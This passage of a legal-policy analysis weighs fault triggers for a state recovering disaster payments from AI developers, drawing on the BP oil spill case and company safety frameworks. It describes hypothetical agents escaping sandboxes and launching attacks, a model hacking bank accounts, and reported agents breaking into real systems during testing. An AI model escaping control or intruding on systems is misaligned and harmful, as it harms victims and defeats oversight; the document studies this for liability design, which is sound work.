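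The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana adopted the government's definition of gross negligence and found that BP had met it. Because an earlier appeal decision had left the definition unclear, the court also considered recklessness. It found that both men had been reckless, which was also enough for willful misconduct.

The court reasoned that care must increase with danger. It cited an 1822 opinion that said leaving a bag of apples unattended in the street is ordinary neglect, while leaving a bag of jewels there is gross negligence. By the same logic, skipping a test might be careless for a spelling checker but grossly negligent for an agent that can hack into hospitals.

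As a second basis for its finding, the court held that eight negligent decisions by BP, at least three of them made to save money, together amounted to gross negligence. This could matter for AI, because a bad release may result from many shortcuts, none of them extreme.

The court assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean, which ran the rig, and 3 percent to Halliburton, a contractor. It found Transocean and Halliburton only negligent. It called some of Halliburton's conduct involving the cement egregious but assigned no fault for it, because the unstable cement had not caused the blowout. Under a gross negligence trigger, a state could have recovered only from BP. If each company owed only its own share, BP would owe about $25.5 billion of a $38 billion payment.

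BP said that gross negligence was "a very high bar that was not met" (ABA Journal, *BP grossly negligent in Gulf oil spill, federal judge rules*). It asked the court to amend the findings or hold a new trial, but the court refused in November 2014 (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015).

In a later case before the NPFC, the Coast Guard office that manages the federal oil spill fund, claimants argued that the office's definition of gross negligence wrongly left out conscious disregard of risk. They also argued that the office had to prove that the liability limit did not apply. An AI statute should settle both questions in advance.

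The safety-regulation trigger can turn into strict liability if the regulation bans an outcome. One federal rule required that a well's cementing prevent fluids from escaping into the sea. In 2012 the court refused to let a breach of this rule lift the liability limit, reasoning that the rule was equivalent to a ban on oil spills, but it reversed its position in 2014. Similarly, if an AI regulation said that agents must never escape, every escape would be a breach, however careful the developer had been. If the regulation instead required developers to repeat failed tests, a breach would still depend on what the developer did.

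### Whose fault counts

Vidrine and Hafle were not executives, and BP argued that it should face the higher penalties only if the company itself had authorized or approved their conduct. The court held the company responsible for its employees' gross negligence. It noted that in 1990 Congress had removed a requirement that the fault lie within the owner's "privity and knowledge", which courts had taken to mean the knowledge of managers and supervisors.

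The same conduct did not make BP liable for punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant. The appeals court's precedent required that the misconduct come from corporate policy, or that an official with policy-making authority take part in it or approve it. The judge was uncomfortable with this rule, observing that pressurized oil and gas presumably don't behave differently when an executive misreads the test. He also found that BP would have been liable under the rules of two other federal appeals courts, which consider whether the employee was acting as a manager.

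A rule that counts any employee's fault gives a developer reason to supervise everyone, but it could expose the developer to a $38 billion claim because one junior engineer ignored instructions. Counting only senior officials, as the "principal officials" test in defense contracts does, encourages executives to leave dangerous decisions to other people. A reasonable compromise would count anyone with authority over testing, security or release. The rule should include contractors, as the Oil Pollution Act does. Otherwise, a developer could hire an outside firm to do its testing and disclaim the firm's mistakes.

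The facts that make a release dangerous are sometimes spread among a company's employees. A tester might know that the agent can escape, and a salesperson might know that hospitals will run it without monitoring, while the manager who approves the release knows neither. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction after the trial judge had told jurors to add together what its employees knew. In 2010 another appeals court rejected that approach in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, because combining employees' knowledge could attribute guilty knowledge to a company when no individual had it.

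This matters little for negligence, since failing to pass on the test result is itself careless, but it matters much more if the state must prove conscious disregard. A statute could avoid the problem by treating managers as knowing what a reasonable reporting system would have told them. Similarly, under shipping law, a shipowner can lose its limit on liability because of what its managers should have known, even if they didn't know it.

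### Harm that no human intended

An AI agent that plans a break-in and carries it out appears to act deliberately. Employers are often liable for deliberate wrongs that their employees commit at work, and Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes proposals to apply this rule to AI as models become more autonomous. A state might therefore argue that the model's act was the developer's willful misconduct.

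A legislature should reject that argument. The employer's rule makes a company pay for someone else's wrong even if the company was careful, so it is a form of strict liability. Most attacks by an AI agent would involve steps that look purposeful. If those steps counted as the developer's willful misconduct, even the highest fault trigger would apply to nearly every attack, and a careful developer would owe as much as a reckless one. A legislature that wants this result should adopt strict recovery openly.

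The state should instead look at what people at the company decided. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a user who tells a model to make money, after which it hacks into bank accounts. They suggest the developer might be liable for failing to guard against this malfunction. If managers had repeatedly seen the model do this in tests and released it anyway, their decision to release it could be willful misconduct, even though none of them wanted a theft.

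Fault is harder to assign when the developer also uses AI to run its safety tests and approve releases. Suppose the testing system wrongly reports that an agent passed, and no human reads the underlying results. If the trigger requires that a person knew of the danger, the developer can reduce its liability by taking people out of the process. An objective standard avoids this because the court can treat the approval as the company's own decision and ask whether approving the release on those results was an extreme departure from reasonable care.

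### How each trigger affects spending on safety

In the standard economic model, which Shavell sets out, a company spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care minimizes the total cost to society, *x + p(x)h*. At that level, which economists write as *x\**, another dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

−*p′(x\*)h* = 1

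Under strict liability, a company that can pay for the whole loss bears all of *x + p(x)h*, so it chooses *x\**. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts require exactly that much care. A company that spends *x\** pays only for its care. If it spends less, it also has to pay for accidents, which raises its expected total cost.

The developer in the worked example cannot pay for the whole loss. Call its retention *R* ($2 billion) and the further amount the state can collect *C* ($15 billion). The safeguard reduces the chance of an attack from *p₀* (2 percent) to *p₁* (1 percent). If the developer considers only its own money, the most it will pay for the safeguard is:

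| Rule | Formula | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence trigger | *p₀(R + C) − p₁R* | $320 million |
| Strict recovery | *(p₀ − p₁)(R + C)* | $170 million |
| A higher trigger that leaving out the safeguard does not meet | *(p₀ − p₁)R* | $20 million |

The safeguard is worth $400 million to society, so none of these rules gives the developer enough reason to buy every worthwhile safeguard. But a negligence trigger comes closer than strict recovery. Under strict recovery, the safeguard halves the chance that the developer will owe $17 billion. Under a negligence trigger, it also removes the $15 billion claim if an attack still happens.

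That advantage depends on how well courts judge care. A court applying strict liability only has to measure the loss, while one applying negligence must also find out what the developer did, what else the developer could have done, and how much that would have cost and helped. Shavell adds that courts will overlook some kinds of care, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror. A court might likewise never learn how closely a tester examined a strange result. Strict recovery gives the developer a reason to take that kind of care too.

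### What happens when courts make mistakes

Let *q₀* be the chance that a court finds the developer negligent if it left out the safeguard, and *q₁* the chance that it wrongly does so if the developer installed it. Under a negligence trigger, the developer buys the safeguard if its cost is less than:

*(p₀ − p₁)R + (p₀q₀ − p₁q₁)C*

With perfect courts, buying the $100 million safeguard reduces the developer's expected liability by $320 million. If courts find negligence 70 percent of the time without the safeguard and 20 percent of the time with it, the reduction is $200 million. If they find negligence 30 percent of the time either way, so the verdict doesn't depend on the developer's conduct, the reduction is only $65 million, and the developer won't buy the safeguard because it costs more than it saves.

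Uncertainty can also lead to too much care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled a company that chooses how risky its conduct will be without knowing exactly where a court will draw the line. Let *r* be the riskiness of its conduct, *L(r)* the expected harm, and *F(r)* the chance that a court will find it liable. At the level of risk that is best for society, *r\**, the company's incentive to take slightly more risk is:

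*[1 − F(r\*)]L′(r\*) − F′(r\*)L(r\*)*

The part before the minus sign reflects the chance of getting away with extra risk. The part after it reflects how a little more care makes the company less likely to have to pay for the loss at all. A positive result means the company is too careless, and a negative one means it is too careful. Too much care is more likely when the expected harm is large and a small change in conduct greatly affects the chance of liability.

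Suppose the developer has installed the safeguard but still has a 30 percent chance of being wrongly found negligent after an attack. It could spend $20 million on outside reports that make the agent no safer but reduce that chance to 10 percent. It would buy the reports because they would reduce its expected payments by $30 million. Some spending of this kind is worthwhile, however. Kierans and colleagues argue that better records of safety work can both reduce a developer's liability and make useful oversight possible.

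A gross negligence trigger reduces this defensive spending, because a careful developer has less reason to fear that a court will find an extreme departure from reasonable care. But it also weakens the incentive to avoid ordinary carelessness. Even if there were a 20 percent chance that a court would treat omitting the safeguard as gross negligence, the developer would spend at most $80 million on the safeguard.

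### How much risky activity takes place

A careful company can still cause harm, and it usually causes more as its activity increases. In one of Shavell's examples, a product costs $12 to make with proper care and still causes an average of $3 in accidental harm. Under a negligence rule, the careful manufacturer doesn't pay for that harm and can sell the product for $12. A customer who values it at $13 buys one, although its full cost is $15. Under strict liability, the price is $15 and the customer doesn't buy it. In practice, courts never find a company negligent for making too much, although in theory they could.

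Suppose a developer with the safeguard in place is deciding whether to release the agent. A $40 billion attack still has a 1 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $400 million. The developer expects to pay $20 million of that under a negligence trigger and $170 million under strict recovery. If the release would earn it $100 million, it goes ahead under the negligence trigger but not under strict recovery. Stopping the release is not necessarily better for society, because the agent's customers might gain much more than the developer earns.

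Trout favors strict liability for AI catastrophes, with a cap and compulsory insurance, and suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce activity without making developers more careful. American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon. If that requirement remains, widespread use of AI agents could make courts less willing to impose strict liability, so a legislature that wants strict liability should write it into the statute.

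### The case for each trigger

*Strict recovery* spares the state a trial over fault and discourages releases whose benefits don't justify the risk. Its main drawback is that a careful developer still owes $15 billion after an attack, so developers gain less from buying a safeguard. A fee that rises with the risk could also discourage releases that aren't worth the risk.

*Negligence* gives the developer in the worked example the strongest reason to buy the safeguard if courts rule accurately. Accurate rulings are hard while courts have so few AI precedents.

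A *gross negligence* threshold makes sense if legislators expect frequent mistakes or want to reassure investors. It needs support from fines or regulation, because the recovery claim does almost nothing to deter ordinary carelessness.

*Willful misconduct* is the weakest choice. It applies to a developer that knowingly releases an agent likely to attack people but, depending on the definition, may not apply to a developer that ignores obvious warnings.

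A *graduated scale* lets the state recover a larger share the worse the developer's fault. The table shows how much of its $38 billion payment the state could claim under each rule and, in parentheses, how much it would collect. The percentages in the last column are illustrative.

| Developer's conduct | Strict recovery | Negligence trigger | Gross negligence trigger | Willful misconduct trigger | Graduated scale |
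|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | 100% ($15 billion) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary negligence | 100% ($15 billion) | 100% ($15 billion) | 0% | 0% | 15% ($5.7 billion) |
| Gross negligence | 100% ($15 billion) | 100% ($15 billion) | 100% ($15 billion) | 0% | 30% ($11.4 billion) |
| Recklessness | 100% ($15 billion) | 100% ($15 billion) | 100% ($15 billion) | 0% or 100%, depending on the definition | 100% ($15 billion) |
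| Willful misconduct | 100% ($15 billion) | 100% ($15 billion) | 100% ($15 billion) | 100% ($15 billion) | 100% ($15 billion) |

The percentages have to take account of what the developer can pay. The state can collect only $15 billion, about 39 percent of what it paid victims, so any larger claim recovers the same amount. On a scale of 50, 75 and 100 percent, the developer would pay $15 billion at every step.

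The lowest step also has to be high enough to affect the developer's decisions. At 10 percent recovery for ordinary negligence, the developer would spend at most $96 million on the safeguard, slightly less than the safeguard costs. At 15 percent, it would spend up to $134 million. These figures assume courts that make no mistakes, so a real scale might need a higher first step.

A graduated scale makes a mistaken finding of ordinary negligence less expensive for the developer, but it gives lawyers more boundaries to fight over. In this example, the difference between negligence and gross negligence is worth $5.7 billion. Calfee and Craswell show that liability shares that rise with fault can also lead to too much or too little care, for much the same reasons that an uncertain standard can.

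Even so, a graduated scale is probably the best starting point while courts have little experience of judging AI developers. It puts a price on ordinary carelessness without making every disputed mistake cost the developer $15 billion. A statute could define it as follows:

> **Degree of fault.** (1) The State may recover 15 percent of the Fund's payments if the developer was negligent, 30 percent if grossly negligent, and 100 percent if it was reckless or committed willful misconduct. (2) Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, given the likelihood and size of the possible harm. The State need not prove that anyone knew of the danger. (3) Recklessness is taking a plainly unreasonable risk of serious physical or financial harm while knowing, or having reason to know, the facts that make it so. (4) The developer is responsible for the fault of any employee or contractor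 with authority over testing, security or release. A decision the developer delegates to an AI system counts as the developer's own. (5) A harmful act by an AI system does not by itself prove the developer's fault.

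## Using breach of the developer's own safety framework as a trigger

A court deciding whether an AI developer was negligent has to work out what a careful developer would have done, with few precedents to follow. If the developer promised in its safety framework to test every agent for escapes and then released one untested, the state could rely on the broken promise instead of arguing about what reasonable care required.

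The developer writes its own safety framework, and a company that may owe billions of dollars for breaching it has good reason to promise very little. Breach of the framework can therefore strengthen a negligence trigger, but it is a poor replacement for one.

### What the frameworks promise

Most frameworks have five parts. *Risk thresholds* describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. *Evaluations* are tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold, and *safeguards* are the protections it then needs. *Decision rules* set out who approves a release and on what grounds. *Revision provisions* let the company change any part of the framework.

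OpenAI's safety framework is the Preparedness Framework, and its April 2025 version still applied in early 2026. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect in February 2026. A court could check some of the promises in each framework from a few documents, but could hardly check others at all.

| Developer | Commitment | Could a court test it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal safety group reviews reports on a high-risk model's abilities and safeguards before release | Yes, from the reports and the group's records |
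| OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Hardly, because the court would have to supply its own standard |
| OpenAI | The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but must acknowledge this publicly | Partly. The public notice is easy to check, but the judgment behind it is not |
| Anthropic | The company publishes a risk report every three to six months | Yes, from the dates |
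| Anthropic | The company will delay development if its leaders think that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Hardly, because the promise depends on what the leaders believe |
| Anthropic | The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals | Publication yes, but the goals themselves are not binding |

The promises in these frameworks that are easiest to test are mostly about procedure. A court can establish that a report was late, but a late report rarely causes a disaster. Whether the safeguards were good enough matters far more, and to decide that under the frameworks, a court would still have to apply something like a negligence test.

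A framework may also set its thresholds too high to cover the accident. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The $40 billion attack in the worked example is well below the financial threshold. OpenAI would still have to run the tests it had promised, but its lawyers could argue that it never promised to prevent a loss of that size.

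### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but legislators have started to require them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI this way.

California legislated first with *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models.

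SB 53 makes it unlawful for a developer to violate its own safety framework, but it hardly regulates what the developer commits to. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so a developer could comply with a fairly weak approach, as long as it described that approach honestly and followed it. A developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

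The act leaves other legal remedies intact, so a pay-and-recover statute could use the same framework as a trigger without conflicting with the act. But a developer that built a dangerous model with less computing power would have no legal duty to write a framework for it and might have nothing to breach.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

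An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act was stricter. It required developers to state their commitments in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had kept them, and to record tests so that someone else could repeat them. A pay-and-recover statute should copy both rules.

In the European Union, companies can choose to sign the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and explain each update in a dated list of changes. Breaking the code is not automatically illegal, because a company can show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. If it can't, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

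In the worked example, the developer saves $100 million by leaving out the safeguard. If its framework required the safeguard, it would risk a $1 million penalty in California for a single violation, whereas a company with $50 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $1.5 billion.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring safety frameworks. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text would require large developers to publish and follow a framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). At that rate, a breach would have to last 100 days before the penalty matched the safeguard's $100 million cost.

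The July text goes further than SB 53 in two ways. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to report whether they had "substantially complied" and to explain any "material deviations". The bill's definitions don't cover what makes a deviation material, which a state seeking $38 billion would need to know.

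Representative Lori Trahan has since produced a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it contains no binding federal safety standards and compares it with two rivals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a release, and the SAFE AI Act, which would require models to meet standards that the government sets.

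State law could also change. An earlier federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, might override California's and New York's rules for developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Since the outcome is uncertain, a pay-and-recover statute should contain its own duty to keep a framework instead of incorporating California's by reference.

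On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord that made promises to the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports the phrase "morally binding".

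The accord originally had no dates. In December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to publish a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. Those standards could become the companies' most specific safety promises yet. But the pledges remain voluntary, and a statute would have to say that breaching one of these standards counts as breaching the framework.

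### Bills that protect developers who publish

Illinois SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would instead use safety documents to protect developers from liability. A frontier developer would not be liable for catastrophic harm if it had published a safety protocol and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

In the worked example, a negligent developer that had published the right documents would owe the victims nothing, so a state relying on subrogation would recover nothing. An independent statutory claim could survive only if the statute made clear that the shield does not apply to it.

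The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is narrower. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes a mistake. In return, the developer would have to publish and update technical documentation and the instructions that govern the model's behavior. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

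The July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors to judge whether their frameworks were adequate. It would bar lawsuits against those assessors over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If a careless assessor had passed the framework in the worked example, the state could not recover any of the $37 billion in property and economic losses from that assessor.

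Publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a developer, so a liability shield would be a generous reward for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a policy blueprint, argues that liability with "no blanket safe harbor" would create consequences for breaching the developer's other obligations. A legislature could offer a smaller reward for good documents, such as a lower fee for the backstop, and still let the state recover from a developer at fault.

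### Alleged breaches and loosened promises

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned OpenAI. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

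OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It read the wording as requiring the safeguards only if a model had both high cybersecurity ability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and its tests indicated that this model lacked the second. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

A $38 billion recovery claim could depend on a dispute like this one. American courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and a statute could apply the same rule to developers' frameworks. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly. The rule would not help with a vague promise such as "appropriate safeguards", because the court would have no competing readings to choose between.

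Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation only weeks later. In a letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul, citing the delay. Google had called the March release experimental, and it replied that it was keeping its commitments.

Anthropic has loosened its policy openly. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by certain employees with access to the systems that run its models. The change appears in the policy's published revision history, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized it.

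Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to halt training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for one company to keep such promises while its competitors raced ahead.

These episodes show that critics are right to worry about ambiguous wording, late documents, and changes made shortly before a release, though none establishes that a developer broke the law. Outsiders may also miss a breach. Advocacy groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies follow "their own commitments to security and safety".

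### Why liability could weaken the promises

Courts have faced a similar problem with ordinary businesses. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in the garden section of an Indiana store. The trial judge told jurors that they could treat Wal-Mart's safety manual as evidence of what the company considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may demand more of its employees than the law does. It also wanted businesses to be free to adopt better practices without turning them into legal duties.

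New York's highest court was stricter in 2005. A man with Parkinson's disease had fallen onto another audience member at the Metropolitan Opera while returning to his seat in the dark. The opera house's own rules called for ushers to help people once the lights went down. The court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and isn't evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

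Under existing American law, a developer's breach of its own safety framework may help the state prove negligence but would not usually be enough on its own. A statute can make it enough, and the case for doing so is stronger than with a store manual, because a large AI developer publishes its framework, may have a legal duty to follow it, and relies on it to reassure governments and customers.

The incentive problem remains. In the worked example, a careful developer that has installed the safeguard still faces a 1 percent chance of the attack. Suppose its detailed framework contains hundreds of promises, and there is a 20 percent chance that investigators will find it broke at least one. If any breach lets the state collect $15 billion, the framework adds $30 million to the developer's expected costs. A vague framework that cut the chance of a breach to 2 percent would add only $3 million.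 Replacing the detailed promises with vague ones would therefore save the developer $27 million in expected costs without making its agent any safer.

A careless developer gains much more from deleting a promise before release. If it plans to skip a promised evaluation and leave out the safeguard, it faces a 2 percent chance of owing $15 billion, or an expected $300 million. If breach of the framework is the only trigger, deleting the promise first avoids all of that liability.

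### Four ways to keep the promises useful

A *statutory minimum* would prevent developers from adopting frameworks that promise nothing. The legislature could require every framework to include certain evaluations, a named person who approves releases, and a rule for what happens after a failed test. Since the right tests change quickly, a regulator would have to update the details.

The regulated companies will try to influence that minimum. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that a leaked draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The letter from ARI and its allies asks the Senate to have the government, not the companies, set binding standards. Even if the minimum is good, developers who would otherwise have promised more may stop at it.

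*Approval by a regulator* could catch vague language before anyone relies on it. An official could send back a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards and ask what they are. Governments are short of the expertise this takes. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for government assessment is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. But it adds that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

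Approval also lets the developer argue in court that the government considered the framework good enough. The statute should specify that approval is not a defense to negligence. Otherwise, the government could lose a claim worth $15 billion because an official approved a framework in a hurry.

Freezing the framework at release would prevent a developer from rewriting its promises after an attack, but not from changing them shortly before release. Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, so a simple freeze would have applied the narrower version to that model.

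SB 53 also leaves a gap by giving a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so the published framework on release day may not be the one its staff are using. A statute could hold the developer to the most protective version it had published in the previous twelve months, unless a regulator had approved the change. Developers need to be able to replace outdated tests, so an equally protective substitute should count as compliance. The same rule should apply from the date a company starts using a model extensively internally, since an agent can escape before release.

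*Keeping negligence as a parallel trigger* is the strongest response to the objection. If courts would find the careless developer negligent 70 percent of the time anyway, it still faces an expected $210 million after deleting its promise, so the deletion saves it $90 million instead of $300 million. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because a company that removes a test from its framework a week before skipping it has created good evidence that it knew the test mattered.

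### Which breaches should count

A statute could let the state recover after *any breach* of the framework. This is the easiest rule to apply, but it would make a developer liable for $38 billion if an employee filed a form on the wrong day. It also gives developers the strongest incentive to write vague promises into their frameworks.

Requiring a *material breach* excludes trivial breaches. A breach could count as material if the promise was important for preventing catastrophic harm and the developer substantially broke it. But a material breach may have nothing to do with the loss. Suppose a developer skipped every test it had promised to run on whether its AI agent could help someone build biological weapons, and the agent then carried out a cyberattack. The breach was serious, and regulators should punish it, but running the tests would not have prevented the attack.

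A third rule requires a *breach that contributed to the loss*. This connects what the developer pays to what it did wrong, but even a small breach can qualify. For example, if two people were supposed to sign a test result and only one did, the missing signature might have contributed to the attack because the second person would have noticed the escape. The best rule requires a breach that is both material and connected to the loss.

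British insurance law has a useful test for whether a breach is connected to a loss. Insurers used to be able to refuse a claim because the customer had broken a term that had no bearing on the loss. Section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 limits this. If a term tends to reduce a particular kind of risk, the insurer can't use a breach of it to refuse a claim when the customer proves that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. For example, a shopkeeper whose policy requires a working burglar alarm can still claim for flood damage if the alarm was broken.

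Under section 11, the customer has to show that the breach could not have made the loss more likely, which is harder than showing that it did not cause the loss. Applied to AI, the rule would make the developer show that breaking its promise could not have made the catastrophe more likely. That seems fair, because the developer chose the promise and knows why it made it.

In *Mok Petro Energy v Argo* (2024), the English High Court suggested that the test in section 11 concerns compliance with the whole term, not the particular way in which the customer broke it. If a framework required staff to run an escape test and file the results within a week, a developer might run the escape test properly but file the results late. Complying with the whole term would reduce the risk of an attack, so the developer might fail the legal test even though the late filing was harmless. An AI statute should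 base its test on the specific breach.

The following clause would fit the graduated scale described earlier, under which the state recovers 15 percent of its payments from a negligent developer:

> **Breach of a safety framework.** (1) If a developer materially breached its safety framework, the court must presume that the developer was negligent, unless the developer proves that it took another precaution at least as protective. (2) The court must presume that the breach contributed to the covered event, unless the developer proves that the breach could not have increased the risk of that event or the size of the loss. (3) The developer must comply with the most protective framework it published in the twelve months before it released the model or began using it extensively, unless the regulator approved a later change. (4) Neither compliance with a framework nor a regulator's approval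 of it is a defense to negligence.

The presumption covers only ordinary negligence, so a state that wants more than 15 percent has to prove worse conduct in the usual way. A developer that promises more than its competitors takes on some additional risk under this clause, which it can limit by keeping its promises or replacing them with something equally good.

### A skipped evaluation and a late report

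In the first version of the worked example, the developer's framework requires it to run an escape test before releasing any agent, and to use the $100 million safeguard if the agent fails. The head of testing skips the test because the release is behind schedule. The test would have revealed the route out of the sandbox that the agent later uses to begin the $40 billion attack.

This breach is clearly material, and the developer cannot show that it was irrelevant. Under the graduated scale, the state recovers $5.7 billion, or $11.4 billion if it also proves gross negligence.

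The presumption matters more if the attack destroys the records and nobody learns how the agent escaped. The safeguard would have halved the chance of an attack, so there is a 50 percent chance that it would have prevented the one that occurred. Civil courts normally require more than 50 percent, so with no other evidence, a state that had to prove that the breach caused the attack would lose. Under the clause, it would win, because the missing safeguard plainly increased the risk. The drawback is that the developer would sometimes pay for an attack that the safeguard would not have stopped.

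In the second version, the developer runs the test and installs the safeguard even though the agent passes. The developer's framework also promises a public risk report on the day of release, but the report comes out three weeks late. It is accurate and contains nothing that would have led a customer or regulator to act differently. The agent later escapes by a route that even a competent tester would not have checked.

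| Breach that triggers recovery | State collects after the skipped evaluation | State collects after the late report |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach, full recovery | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Material breach, full recovery | $15 billion | Probably $0 |
| Breach that contributed to the loss, full recovery | $15 billion | $0 |
| The clause above, with the graduated scale | $5.7 billion | $0 |

California could still fine the developer up to $1 million for the late report, which is a more sensible response to a missed deadline.

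Missing a deadline in the framework can cause harm. Suppose the framework promises to warn customers within 24 hours if an agent escapes, and the developer waits five days while the attack spreads. If a prompt warning would have prevented $10 billion of the $40 billion loss, the state's claim for the breach should cover what it paid toward that $10 billion, but not the damage that customers could not have avoided.

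## Proving fault and causation after an AI catastrophe

The state can fairly easily prove that a developer warned its customers late if the developer's records show when it learned that an agent had escaped. The rest of the case is usually harder because the state has to reconstruct what the agent did and what people at the company knew, largely from evidence that the developer holds.

Under a negligence trigger, the state has to prove the four points below. Their order matters because investigators don't know whose test results to ask for until they know which version of which model acted.

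| What the state must prove | Records that could show it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model acted | The developer's logs of its agents' actions, victims' network logs, account and payment records | Victims erased their logs when they restored their systems, or the attacker ran a downloaded model that kept none |
| The model's conduct caused the loss | Victims' system records, incident reports, the compensation office's claim files | Another attacker or an ordinary fault may have caused some of the damage |
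| What the developer knew or should have known | Evaluation results, staff messages, release decisions, reports of earlier incidents, staff testimony | Nobody ran the test, or staff gave their warnings only in conversation |
| Which precaution would have prevented the loss | Tests of the safeguard, cost estimates, reruns of the model with the safeguard in place | The developer deleted that version of the model |

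### Which model acted

Victims may not notice that an AI agent has attacked them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organizations' systems during security tests. The two organizations that Anthropic was able to contact had not detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Fortune reported that by mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In one, on June 19, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found the breach later, in a review of billions of agent runs. Services Australia,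 the agency responsible for the portal, started investigating after OpenAI emailed it in September.

A developer's search of its own logs can also miss an attack. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model runs and found the three incidents. In August, while gathering records for outside investigators, it discovered a fourth incident, from January, in records the search had left out. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A developer that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the January records before August.

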